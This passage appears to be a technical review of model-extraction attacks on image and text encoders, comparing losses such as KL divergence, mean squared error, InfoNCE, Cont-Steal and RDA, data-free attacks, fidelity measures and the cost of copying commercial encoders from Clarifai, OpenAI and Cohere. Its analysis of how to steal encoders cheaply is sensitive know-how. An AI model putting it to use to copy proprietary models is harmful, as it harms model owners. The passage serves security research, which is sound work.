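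$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} \approx K\,\frac{\big(e^{1/(2T^2)}\big)^2}{e^{2/T^2}} = K e^{-1/T^2}.$$

For $K=512$, this gives about 190 features at $T=1$, 458 at $T=3$ and 507 at $T=10$. At temperatures well below 1, a few of the largest features dominate and the approximation is no longer accurate. Raw features with a larger spread behave like standardised ones at a lower temperature, so KL divergence at temperature 1 can be nearly a distance loss on one encoder and nearly a hard-label loss on another.

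Running distillation on standardised features at several temperatures would test whether the exponential weighting causes the failures. If accuracy rose steeply with temperature, the weighting would be the likely cause. The gradient also shrinks as the temperature rises, so the learning rate would need retuning at each temperature. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake slow training for a bad loss. Both losses should also use the same augmented pictures, number of queries and downstream classifier.

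Another useful control is an untrained surrogate, because random networks can produce useful features. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) plots vectors from a random encoder and a trained one, and the classes form clear clusters in both. Graph networks typically combine each node's data with its neighbours', which can group similar nodes even before training, so image encoders may not do as well. But if an untrained ResNet-34 supported a traffic-sign classifier with more than 9.5% accuracy, distillation must have made the surrogate worse than its starting point, and slow training alone would not explain the result.

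These experiments would take little compute. Liu and colleagues trained one surrogate of the CIFAR10 encoder in 0.12 hours on a single GPU, so twenty runs with different losses, temperatures and learning rates would take about two and a half hours, plus the time to train the downstream classifiers.

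## Losses that compare each feature vector with those of other inputs

A distance loss compares the surrogate's and target's vectors for one picture at a time. For the cat photograph, it does not use the vectors for dogs and trucks. Sha and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because much of a feature vector's usefulness comes from its position relative to other vectors. Their attack, Cont-Steal, uses the vectors of other pictures as "anchors" to help fix each vector's position.

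A surrogate that matched every vector exactly would also reproduce every relation between vectors. The objection therefore applies only to imperfect copies, but in practice all copies are imperfect.

### Equal distances, unequal copies

In this example, the target returns vectors with two features and length 1, so each vector is a direction in a plane. The cat photograph's vector points at 0°, a dog's at 20° and a truck's at 90°. The table compares four surrogates by their average cosine distance from the target and by two contrastive losses, InfoNCE and the Cont-Steal loss, both defined below.

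| Surrogate | Cat | Dog | Truck | Cosine distance | InfoNCE | Cont-Steal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0° | 20° | 90° | 0 | 0.292 | 0.494 |
| Everything turned by 10° | 10° | 30° | 100° | 0.015 | 0.322 | 0.547 |
| Cat and dog merged | 10° | 10° | 100° | 0.015 | 0.462 | 0.768 |
| Cat and dog spread apart | −10° | 30° | 100° | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.235 |

The last three surrogates return vectors 10° away from the original's on every picture, so cosine and $\ell_2$ distance can't distinguish them. The second surrogate is as useful as the original because it only rotates the vectors, and a new downstream classifier can undo the rotation. The third returns the same vector for the cat and the dog, so no classifier can tell them apart from its output. Both contrastive losses are clearly higher for the third than for the second.

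### InfoNCE is a cross-entropy over pictures

Let $\mathbf{t}_i$ and $\mathbf{s}_i$ now stand for the target's and surrogate's whole vectors for picture $i$ in a batch of $N$ pictures. InfoNCE, the loss that SimCLR uses to train encoders, becomes a stealing loss when the target supplies one vector of each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{t}_j)/T}}.$$

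The temperature $T$ is 0.1 in the table. The loss is low when each surrogate vector is more similar to the target's vector for the same picture than to the target's vectors for the other pictures.

This loss is the hard-label cross-entropy that attackers use on classifiers. The pictures in the batch are the classes, the similarities divided by $T$ are the logits, and the correct label for picture $i$ is "picture $i$". The merged surrogate's cat vector is equally similar to the target's cat and dog vectors, so softmax gives each a probability of 0.5 and the loss for the cat picture is $\log 2$.

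Cross-entropy is appropriate here for the same reasons as it is for a classifier. Each position stands for something definite, in this case a picture, and exactly one position is correct. The softmax attack on feature vectors failed because it treated the coordinates of a vector as classes, and coordinates have neither property.

This loss still has one weakness of hard labels. For the exact copy, softmax gives the cat photograph probabilities of 0.65 for cat and 0.35 for dog, because the two target vectors are similar. The label puts all the probability on cat, so training can lower the loss by pushing the cat's vector away from the dog's, which is why the fourth surrogate has a lower loss than the exact copy. With only these three pictures, the loss is lowest when the cat's vector points at about −80°, almost at right angles to the correct direction.

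*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) describes minimising a contrastive loss as maximising the cosine similarity of matching pairs, which leaves out the push away from non-matching vectors. In a batch of hundreds of pictures, the vectors of similar pictures lie on many sides of a given vector and their pushes partly cancel, so real distortions should be much smaller. An attacker could also replace the one-hot label with soft labels computed from the similarities between the target's own vectors, so that an exact copy would minimise the loss.

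Contrastive losses are also less necessary for stealing an encoder than for training one from scratch. SimCLR needs to compare each image with others to prevent collapse, in which the encoder returns the same vector for every input. An attacker already has the target's vectors, which differ from image to image, so even a plain distance loss penalises a copy that collapses.

### What Cont-Steal adds

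Cont-Steal makes two randomly altered versions of each picture and sends one to the target and the other to the surrogate. Its loss for picture $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{t}_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{t}_j)/T}+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{\cos(\mathbf{s}_i,\mathbf{s}_j)/T}}.$$

The second sum, which is new, pushes the surrogate's vectors for different pictures away from each other as well as from the target's vectors. With the batch size of 128 that Sha and colleagues used, each picture becomes a 255-way classification problem. In the three-picture example, the new sum widens the gap between the rotated and merged surrogates from 0.14 to 0.22.

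Their main result is for a CIFAR10 encoder trained with SimCLR. With STL10 as both the source of queries and the downstream task, Cont-Steal reached 71.4% accuracy, against 45.7% for mean squared error. They also copied CLIP's image encoder. With STL10 queries and CIFAR10 as the task, Cont-Steal raised agreement from 55.0% to 90.5%. Queries from Fashion-MNIST gave a smaller gain on CLIP, from 46.5% to 59.8%.

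To test the value of the extra pairs, the paper removes one group of comparisons from the loss. On an encoder trained with BYOL, agreement using STL10 queries was 81.7% for the full loss and 31.4% for the reduced one. However, the paper describes the removed group inconsistently, as comparisons among the surrogate's own vectors in the text but as comparisons with the target's vectors in the table.

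The table's label fits the other results better. Removing the surrogate's own pairs leaves InfoNCE, which reached 80.6% agreement in a separate test with STL10 queries, although the training method and downstream task may have differed. Both reduced losses still pull each surrogate vector towards the target's vector for the same picture, so the low score is surprising either way. The low score isn't good evidence that the surrogate-to-surrogate term matters.

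### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

Besides using a different loss from the mean-squared-error baseline, Cont-Steal trains on altered pictures and queries the target with a new version of each picture in every epoch. The baseline uses the original pictures and needs one query for each.

A comparison in the paper's supplement helps to separate these changes. With STL10 queries and CIFAR10 as the task, mean squared error reached 50.0% accuracy, *StolenEncoder*, which doesn't compare different pictures, 76.7%, InfoNCE 79.7%, and Cont-Steal 82.8%. *StolenEncoder* therefore achieved about 27 of the 33 points separating mean squared error from Cont-Steal without a contrastive loss.

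InfoNCE's own contribution is harder to judge. Sha and colleagues list augmentation among the differences between their attack and the earlier InfoNCE attack, so they may have run InfoNCE without augmentation. If so, a contrastive loss alone raised accuracy by about 30 points, and augmentation and comparisons between pictures are two ways to get a similar improvement.

Their test of smaller budgets includes a comparison with equal numbers of queries, though they don't present it as one. With a tenth of the pictures and 10 epochs, Cont-Steal sends as many queries as the baseline does with all the pictures. Agreement was 56.2% for Cont-Steal and 47.9% for the baseline, a lead of about 8 points. Cont-Steal's lead was more than 30 points when it used all the pictures for 100 epochs.

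The query count also affects the price. Sha and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about $12, including $10 for 10,000 queries. If that means one query for each of 10,000 pictures, following their pseudocode for 100 epochs would cost $1,000 in queries. They estimate that training the SimCLR target from scratch cost $58.68. Storing one vector per picture would avoid most of the query cost, but the attack would then differ from the one they tested.

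### Mean squared error, InfoNCE and soft nearest neighbour

Dziedzic and colleagues compared losses using the same number of queries for each and, for the main losses, no augmentation. Besides InfoNCE, they tried the soft nearest neighbour loss, which has a similar form but usually uses squared $\ell_2$ distances instead of cosine similarities, so vector length matters. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023), a paper on defending encoders, lists these two losses and mean squared error as the ones attackers use.

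In the 9,000-query test on a CIFAR10 encoder, soft nearest neighbour reached 76.9% on CIFAR10, InfoNCE and mean squared error both reached 75.5%, and Wasserstein distance reached 63.9%. These figures may all be too high, because the queries came from CIFAR10's test set, which is also the usual source of test pictures for this task. On a different dataset, of house numbers, InfoNCE reached 69.6% and mean squared error 58.8%.

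They then queried the same target with house-number photographs, varying the number. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in percent.

| Queries | Mean squared error | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43.4 | 38.6 | 40.0 |
| 5,000 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| 10,000 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| 20,000 | 58.1 | 69.3 | 67.2 |
| 50,000 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 70.9 |

Mean squared error performs best at 1,000 queries and InfoNCE at 50,000. A plausible reason is that a surrogate can learn to tell a few hundred pictures apart without copying the finer details of their vectors. Mean squared error still penalizes errors in those details, which helps when there are few vectors to learn from.

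The losses ranked differently against an encoder trained on house numbers. With 9,000 queries from the same dataset, InfoNCE beat mean squared error on all three tasks, but soft nearest neighbour did worse than mean squared error on all three. Against the CIFAR10 encoder, soft nearest neighbour had been the best loss on two of three tasks.

For a larger encoder trained on ImageNet, the order depended on the downstream task:

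| Downstream task | Target | MSE, 50,000 CIFAR10 queries | InfoNCE, 50,000 CIFAR10 queries | MSE, 200,000 ImageNet queries | InfoNCE, 200,000 ImageNet queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 90.3 | 75.7 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.5 | 43.9 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 53.4 |
| STL10 | 94.9 | 27.3 | 56.8 | 47.8 | 81.2 |
| House numbers | 79.4 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| Clothing | 91.9 | 61.7 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 |

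With CIFAR10 queries, mean squared error gave higher accuracy than InfoNCE on CIFAR10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures look most like the queries, and InfoNCE did better on the other datasets. With ImageNet queries, InfoNCE did better on every dataset except house numbers. Some of these differences are probably noise. The mean-squared-error surrogate's accuracy on STL10 went from 49.5% to 27.1% and back to 47.8% as the number of ImageNet queries rose from 50,000 to 100,000 and then 200,000, so a 10-point gap in one column of the table is weak evidence for either loss.

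These experiments also show that an InfoNCE surrogate can work even when its vectors are far from the target's. After 9,000 queries to the CIFAR10 encoder, the average $\ell_2$ distance between the surrogate's vectors and the target's was 44, compared with 34.1 between two separately trained encoders. Surrogates trained with mean squared error and soft nearest neighbour loss had distances of 26.6 and 14.4, respectively. InfoNCE ignores vector length, which may account for much of its surrogate's distance.

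### RDA: averaged vectors, angle and length

Wu and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of Cont-Steal with fewer queries. Their attack is called RDA, for "refine, discriminate and align". In the refining step, they average about ten target vectors per picture before training and call the result a prototype.

The discriminating loss is close to Cont-Steal's, with prototypes in place of the target's vectors. The aligning loss pulls each surrogate vector $\mathbf{s}_i$ towards its prototype $\mathbf{p}_i$:

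$$\mathcal{L}_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\log\|\mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{p}_i\|^2 - \log c_i\Big),$$

where $c_i$ is their cosine similarity, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In practice, Wu and colleagues average both quantities over five altered versions of each picture before taking logarithms. They describe the first term as matching length and the second as matching angle. In fact squared distance depends on both, so the angle counts twice.

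The logarithm gives small errors more weight. An increase in squared distance from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.29 to the loss, while one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.12. With plain squared distance, both increases would add the same amount, and the gradient would shrink as the copy improved. On four downstream tasks, the logarithms raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points over a version without them.

The next table shows the attacks on their CIFAR10 encoder with the same 2,500 pictures. The last column is the surrogate's accuracy as a percentage of the target's, averaged over seven tasks.

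| Attack | Queries | Share of target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distance loss, original pictures only | 2,500 | 64.0 |
| *StolenEncoder* | 2,500 | 82.1 |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 88.5 |
| RDA, one vector per picture | 2,500 | 89.8 |
| RDA, ten vectors per picture | 25,000 | 93.7 |

RDA beat Cont-Steal with a hundredth of the queries. It also did more training per epoch, because it showed the surrogate five altered versions of each picture. To check whether this explained the lead, Wu and colleagues trained the other attacks for 300 epochs instead of 100. RDA remained ahead on CIFAR10.

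Averaging is worthwhile only when the attacker has few pictures. With a fixed budget of 2,500 queries, one query for each of 2,500 pictures gave 76.4% accuracy on CIFAR10, while five queries for each of 500 pictures gave 65.4%. But ten queries for each of 2,500 pictures gave 78.5%, slightly more than the 76.2% that *StolenEncoder* reached with 25,000 different pictures.

### Comparing pictures or ignoring length?

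Wu's ablation is the cleanest test of the losses, as it held the prototypes, pictures and augmentation fixed. Averaged over the seven tasks, InfoNCE scored 69.4%, compared with 61.0% for mean squared error and 72.5% for plain cosine similarity. The discriminating loss alone scored 72.2%, the aligning loss alone 72.6%, and the two together 73.3%.

InfoNCE beat mean squared error by 8 points here, and it also beat it in several experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues. Cosine similarity did better still, even though it doesn't compare pictures with each other. InfoNCE is built from cosine similarities, so its advantage over mean squared error may come largely from ignoring vector length. Sha and colleagues and Dziedzic and colleagues report no cosine baseline, so they can't tell whether the advantage comes from ignoring length or from comparing pictures.

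The full RDA loss beat cosine similarity by an average of only 0.7 points across seven tasks, and that lead came entirely from traffic signs, where it reached 62.8% against 55.5%. On the other six tasks, cosine similarity was ahead by about a third of a point on average. Traffic signs look unlike both the target's training data and the query pictures, so comparisons between pictures may help most on unfamiliar material, but one task is weak evidence for that.

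Wu and colleagues also had to deal with the tendency of contrastive losses to spread vectors apart. CLIP's image vectors lie in tighter groups than an ImageNet encoder's, and too much weight on the discriminating loss would spread them out. The researchers therefore gave the aligning loss 20 times the weight of the discriminating loss when copying CLIP. The surrogate kept 81% to 97% of CLIP's accuracy on four tasks.

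On text, the contrastive Cont-Steal loss did worse than cosine distance. Tamber and colleagues used each loss to copy Cohere's text encoder from 100,000 stored vectors. On six search benchmarks, scored from 0 to 100, cosine distance averaged 52.1, while the Cont-Steal loss averaged 47.1 at a temperature of 0.05 and 21.2 at 0.01. They had to choose the temperatures themselves because the Cont-Steal paper doesn't state one, and further tuning might have narrowed the gap.

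Temperature matters because it controls how strongly a lead in cosine similarity affects the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 makes the correct text 148 times as probable as a rival, so the gradient nearly vanishes even if the surrogate's vector is still far from the target's. At 0.05, the same lead makes it only 2.7 times as probable, so training continues. Tamber and colleagues suspect that the loss may also do harm by pushing apart texts that are similar, as in the fourth row of the three-picture example.

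### When the exact position matters

Contrastive losses look best when the thief trains a new downstream classifier on the copy. But a thief might instead want to use the copy to encode new search queries for a collection that the original encoder has already converted into vectors. No classifier is then trained to adjust for differences, so the copy's vectors must match the original's directly. Tamber and colleagues tested this with cosine distance and their full set of about 8.7 million texts. Their larger copy of Cohere's encoder averaged 51.9 on a set of search tasks, against 52.8 for the original.

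Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) give a similar example for graph encoders in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*. They copied GraphCLIP, which turns part of a network, such as a paper and its citations, into a vector. It classifies a paper by picking the label whose description has the most similar text vector. GraphCLIP's developers trained it with a form of InfoNCE, but the attackers used only squared distance between vectors of length 1. Their best surrogate averaged 62.0% accuracy over seven datasets, against the target's 62.4%, with 2.9 million parameters instead of 128 million. On average, the two models' predictions matched only about 83% of the time.

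Xu and colleagues also explain why no contrastive loss was necessary. Suppose the surrogate's vector is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's for every queried item, and every new item is within $\varepsilon$ of some queried item under both encoders. By the triangle inequality, the two encoders' vectors for a new item are then less than $3\varepsilon$ apart. The text vectors have length 1, so the difference between any two label scores changes by less than $6\varepsilon$. If the target's highest-scoring label leads by at least $6\varepsilon$, it also scores highest under the surrogate. A distance loss therefore preserves relations to other vectors if the distances become small enough and the queries cover the new items well.

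### Attacks without a surrogate dataset

All the attacks described so far need real inputs, whereas data-free attacks generate their own. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) introduced a version for classifiers that adds a second network, the generator, which turns random numbers into images. Training alternates between the generator, which learns to produce images on which the surrogate's and target's outputs differ, and the surrogate, which learns to match the target on those images.

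To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how a small change to an image would alter the disagreement between the target and the copy. The attacker can't calculate this when the target returns only outputs, so the attack estimates it by changing the image slightly in random directions and querying the target again. Each estimate takes extra queries, and the fees for these may use up the money the attacker saves by not collecting images.

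*Data-Free Encoder Stealing Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to encoders. Its attack, DaES, trains the surrogate to minimise the distance between its vectors and the target's on generated images. The largest reported gain in accuracy over earlier attacks is 6.20%, and it comes from a new source of inputs combined with a distance loss.

Other recent work has also kept the existing losses. Before the surrogate is trained, *BESA* repairs vectors that a defender has disturbed, and it can then pass them to existing attacks. No 2026 paper appears to propose a new loss for copying encoders.

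## Whether feature vectors or class answers give away more

Sha et al. and Dziedzic et al. both report that encoders are easier to copy than classifiers. This seems to conflict with the finding that classification losses often fail on feature vectors, which makes encoders look hard to copy.

In experiments by Sha's team, training on feature vectors produced either the best copy or the worst, depending on the loss. The target was a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, the queries were STL10 pictures, and the test task was CIFAR10. A surrogate trained on the confidence scores of a classifier built on that encoder reached 35.9% accuracy. A surrogate trained on the encoder's vectors reached 50.0% with mean squared error but only 16.2% with KL divergence. KL divergence did far better in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, so 16.2% isn't typical of every setup. A feature vector can contain more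 information than a set of scores, but the attacker benefits only if the loss uses the extra information.

### What one answer contains

A label from ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits on average, and reaches that maximum only if the queries produce all ten labels equally often. If nine queries in ten got the same label and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the average would be about 0.8 bits.

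Ten confidence scores contain nine free numbers, because the tenth follows from the other nine. The encoders that Dziedzic and colleagues copied return 512 or 2,048 numbers. Comparing these outputs with a label in bits requires choosing a precision, so the table assumes two decimal places and features between 0 and 2.55.

| Answer | Free numbers | Most bits it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Label, ten classes | One choice of ten | 3.3 |
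| Ten scores | 9 | 42 |
| 512 features | 512 | 4,096 |
| 2,048 features | 2,048 | 16,384 |

These are upper limits on capacity, and real vectors hold less information because many features vary together. Capacity also doesn't measure usefulness. A service that scrambled each picture file into 512 random-looking numbers would fill the same capacity, but a surrogate trained on those numbers could learn nothing that applied to new pictures.

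A better argument starts from how these classifiers are built. The target classifier in both studies is an encoder followed by one linear layer. If the encoder's vector is $t$ and the layer has weights $w_i$ and constants $b_i$, the scores satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_{10}} = (w_i - w_{10})\cdot t + (b_i - b_{10}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,9.$$

Ten scores thus fix nine combinations of the 512 features and leave at least 503 directions undetermined. Two pictures whose vectors differ only along those directions get identical scores, so training on scores gives a surrogate no direct signal for telling them apart. Anyone with the layer's weights can calculate the scores from the vector, but not the reverse.

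Vectors leave out only the layer's weights, which the owner obtained by training on labelled pictures. An attacker who buys vectors must therefore supply labelled pictures to build a classifier, while one who buys scores benefits from the owner's labelling.

### The direct comparisons

The table gives the published results for CIFAR10 encoders trained with SimCLR, in percent. In every row the test task is CIFAR10.

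| Study | Query pictures | Measure | Class answer | Copy from class answers | Copy from vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | CIFAR10 | Agreement | Labels | 71.2 | 78.5 |
| Sha and colleagues | STL10 | Accuracy | Scores | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Sha and colleagues | House numbers | Agreement | Labels | 19.2 | 50.7 |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | CIFAR10 | Accuracy | Labels | 66.9 | 75.5 |

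Feature vectors gave a better copy than class answers each time. Sha's team used mean squared error for the vectors. Dziedzic and colleagues' vector results match those of their InfoNCE attack with 9,000 queries.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested their surrogates on other tasks. On STL10, the copy made from vectors reached 64.6% and the copy made from labels 56.0%. On house numbers, the figures were 69.6% and 38.1%. The choice of loss explains only part of the gap on house numbers, since their mean-squared-error surrogate still reached 58.8% there.

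If the labels were CIFAR10's classes, the nine equations above would predict a large gap on house numbers, because features that distinguish a 3 from an 8 may have no effect on whether the answer is "cat" or "truck". But the paper doesn't make clear whether the target in the house-number test returned CIFAR10 classes or digits. If it returned digits, the attacker was asking which digit a picture of a frog or an aeroplane most resembled, and poor results would be unsurprising for that reason instead.

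### Unequal help for the two attackers

These comparisons favour the attacker who gets vectors, because that attacker also has a labelled dataset, which the attacker who gets class answers may not have. Sha and colleagues test an encoder copy by training a new linear layer on it with labelled pictures from the downstream task. An attacker who copies a classifier doesn't need these labels, because the copy already outputs classes.

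The first attacker has all of CIFAR10's labelled training pictures, so they would hardly need to steal anything to classify CIFAR10. A small network trained from scratch on that dataset reached 91.8% accuracy in experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, well above the 79.0% that Sha's team got by copying vectors. CIFAR10 accuracy is a convenient way to measure an encoder here, but it doesn't represent a thief's situation well.

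As a control, Dziedzic and colleagues removed the last layer of the surrogate trained on labels and fitted a new one with the downstream task's labelled data, exactly as they did for the encoder copy. CIFAR10 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.9%, STL10 accuracy from 52.4% to 56.0% and house-number accuracy from 32.1% to 38.1%. The table above uses the improved figure. Labelled data therefore accounts for only 1.3 of the 9.9 percentage points that originally separated the two copies on CIFAR10.

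The attacks on labels may also have been weak. With 45,000 CIFAR10 pictures and labels alone, Oliynyk's surrogates reached at least 90% agreement when they shared the target's design, compared with 71.2% for Sha's. Oliynyk's targets were more accurate, which makes them easier to copy faithfully, but a difference of almost 20 points probably has other causes too. Sha's simple attack on vectors was also weak. *StolenEncoder* and Cont-Steal, which both use augmentation, beat it by about 27 and 33 points with STL10 queries. Neither study compares the best available label and vector attacks on the same target.

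Pretraining could change the comparison further. An attacker who starts from a public pretrained network already has good general features, much of what the target's vectors would otherwise supply. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 82.7% agreement from 1,000 labels when starting from a pretrained network. The advantage of vectors may be largest for surrogates trained from scratch, but these experiments don't separate the two cases.

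### Why unsuitable queries hurt labels more

When Sha's team replaced CIFAR10 queries with photographs of house numbers, agreement fell from 71.2% to 19.2% for the copy made from labels and from 78.5% to 50.7% for the copy made from vectors. With Fashion-MNIST queries, the copy made from labels reached 18.2% agreement, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

A CIFAR10 classifier has no "none of these" option, so it must label a picture of a house number as a ship, a truck or another of its classes. That label places the picture on one side of a few class boundaries. It gives little information about the boundary between cats and dogs, because none of the queries fall near that boundary. The labels may also be mostly from a few classes, in which case each label gives less information.

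A feature vector for the same house number contains a value for each of the 512 features. Some of these features respond to edges, colours or textures that also occur in pictures of animals and vehicles, so the surrogate can learn to compute them without training on any pictures of animals.

The new linear layer helps here too, since it trains on labelled cats and dogs that the label surrogate never sees. But the encoder still matters, because the KL surrogates in the same study got the same help and reached only 16% to 20% accuracy.

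With augmentation, the source of the queries can matter very little. Liu and colleagues copied their CIFAR10 encoder using part of its own training data, other CIFAR10 pictures, or ImageNet pictures, and accuracy on traffic signs was 78.8%, 78.8% and 79.4%, respectively. For an encoder trained on photographs of food, accuracy was 78.2% with part of its own training data, 78.0% with other food photographs and 78.1% with ImageNet pictures. When copying CLIP, Cont-Steal worked almost as well with house numbers as queries as with STL10 pictures, reaching 89.3% and 90.5% agreement on CIFAR10. It reached only 59.8% with Fashion-MNIST, so some query sets are still too narrow.

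An attacker who wants a general-purpose encoder has a separate reason to vary the queries. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* plots the vectors of several datasets in two dimensions and finds that each dataset occupies its own small region. Queries of one kind therefore cover only a small part of the encoder's output space, and the copy may be poor elsewhere. A two-dimensional plot can hide overlaps and separations, so it shows only roughly how much of the space a query set covers.

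### Useful copies and faithful copies

The copy of Liu's CIFAR10 encoder scored 77.04% on house numbers, compared with 59.63% for its target. The copy of the STL10 encoder also beat its target on house numbers. The CIFAR10 copy is useful, but it can't be faithful to the original when it scores so much higher.

A later result from Liu and colleagues doesn't fit their suggested explanation that house numbers resemble the ImageNet queries. When they used STL10 pictures as queries to copy an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, the copy again did better than the target on house numbers, with 78.6% against 72.7%. STL10's pictures come from ImageNet, so they are unlikely to be closer to house numbers than the target's training set was.

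Cropping is another possible cause, though nobody has tested it. All three targets were trained with random crops, which encourage an encoder to ignore the position of objects in a picture. Position matters in house-number pictures because they often show neighbouring digits at the edges, and the right answer is the digit in the middle. Liu's surrogates were trained without crops, so they may have kept more information about position.

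The surrogate's own design can also add to its accuracy. For example, the ResNet-34 copy of the poor VGG19 encoder reached 41.7% accuracy on traffic signs, while the target reached 26.9%. Closer imitation of the target can't explain this improvement.

Downstream tests with a linear classifier have a further blind spot. Suppose the surrogate returns $s = At + b$ for every picture, where $A$ is any invertible matrix and $b$ any fixed vector. A classifier that scores the target's vectors as $w\cdot t + c$ has an exact equivalent on the surrogate's vectors:

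$$w\cdot t + c = \big(A^{-\top}w\big)\cdot s + \big(c - w\cdot A^{-1}b\big).$$

The new classifier only needs different weights and a different constant. With 512 features, $A$ contains 262,144 numbers, and an attacker could get almost all of them wrong without necessarily losing accuracy. In practice, a matrix that shrinks some directions almost to zero would do harm, because training would have to find very large weights to compensate.

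Copies of an encoder can be equally useful for classification even if one matches the target's vectors less closely. After 9,000 queries, the mean-squared-error and InfoNCE surrogates of Dziedzic and colleagues both reached 75.5% accuracy on CIFAR10. Yet the InfoNCE surrogate's vectors were farther from the target's than those of an independently trained encoder. Even with 50,000 queries, their $\ell_2$ distance from the target's was 40, compared with 34.1 for the independent encoder. The $\ell_2$ distance doesn't distinguish a harmless linear change from real errors. Fitting the best linear map from the surrogate's vectors to the target's, then measuring the remaining error on new pictures, could separate the two.

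Even a good fit between two encoders' vectors wouldn't prove theft. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes ALGEN, a 2025 method for reconstructing text from another model's vectors. ALGEN uses a linear map to convert those vectors into the vector space of a separately built encoder, so it relies on the two encoders having much in common even though neither is a copy of the other.

An attacker who wants to fool the original model needs more than a useful copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes fidelity as matching the target even on adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. This is stricter than agreement on ordinary test pictures. Sha and colleagues altered pictures to fool a copy made with Cont-Steal, then tested the target on them. Its accuracy fell to between 13% and 20%, depending on the method. Pictures altered to fool an unrelated network trained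 on house numbers lowered it to between 19% and 25%, so using the copy reduced accuracy by only 4 to 6 percentage points more.

### Text encoders

Document search tests a copy's fidelity more strictly than training a new classifier does, because search compares vectors directly. Tamber and colleagues tested their copies of two commercial text encoders by having the copy encode only the search queries, only the documents, or both, while the original encoded the rest. The table shows average scores out of 100 for their larger copies on 17 search tasks.

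| Target | Original only | Copy encodes queries | Copy encodes documents | Copy encodes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 52.8 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI | 52.5 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 |

On average, using the original and the copy together worked better than using the copy alone, probably because the original is the better encoder and the copy then adds errors to only the queries or only the documents. But on a collection of COVID-19 research, the OpenAI copy scored 59.9 when it encoded only the queries and 68.7 when it encoded both queries and documents. The copy presumably made some of the same errors on both, which did less harm than having those errors on only one side.

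These results also suggest that the number of values in an encoder's vectors is a poor guide to how easily it can be copied. OpenAI's model returned 3,072 numbers per text and Cohere's 1,024, yet the OpenAI model was harder to copy. On two tests close to the training data, a smaller Cohere copy trained on 100,000 texts averaged 67.5, against 71.1 for the original. The corresponding OpenAI copy averaged 59.4, against 71.7 for the original, and reached only 64.9 with 400,000 texts. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's encoder is based on BERT, the public language model from which their copies started. If so, similarity between target and surrogate mattered more than the number of values.

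An attacker doesn't have to copy only one target. Tamber's team joined the OpenAI and Cohere vectors end to end and trained one model on the result. It averaged 57.7 on six tests, compared with 56.7 for the Cohere copy and 55.0 for the OpenAI copy. Both originals scored higher, at 59.1 and 60.2.

Search results are sensitive to small differences between encoders. *Embedding Inference Attack* identifies which of several known encoders a search system uses by sending it queries and comparing the documents it returns with those each candidate returns. It compares them using the Jaccard index, the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of five documents have four in common, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. The paper also reports earlier findings that encoders with similar vectors can return largely different top-ten lists. The same index would be a good measure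 of a stolen encoder's fidelity, and it needs no labelled data.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from commercial text vectors. They used vec2text, in which one network guesses the text and a second corrects the guess, using the difference between the guess's vector and the real one. With at most five corrections, vec2text recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from the vectors of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces. From Mistral's vectors, it recovered 18.5% and 31.6%.

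A label with ten possible values could never identify one text among thousands, so the result is strong evidence that vectors can be very detailed. However, the rates come from one attack and one training run, and stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier. The result is weaker evidence about model stealing, because an attacker copying an encoder already knows every text sent to it and wants to learn how the encoder turns texts into vectors. A vector could identify its text perfectly and still be hard for a surrogate to predict.

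### What a copy costs

Liu's team spent $16 on Clarifai queries to copy its encoder, compared with $931.60 to train and test four classifiers through the service. Every query costs the same, so the 58-fold saving comes entirely from sending fewer pictures. Copying would save money only for a customer who needed more than 5,000 vectors, and the saving would grow with every new picture to classify.

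Neither amount includes the cost of computing power or of collecting pictures, but both costs were minor for the copy, which trained in about 0.1 hours on one GPU and used a public dataset. Liu and colleagues didn't copy a paid classifier, so the experiment doesn't compare the cost of vectors with the cost of labels.

The savings in computing can be much larger than the savings in fees. OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder for 432 hours on 592 GPUs, or 255,744 GPU-hours. Liu's copy took 53.9 hours to train on one GPU of a different type.

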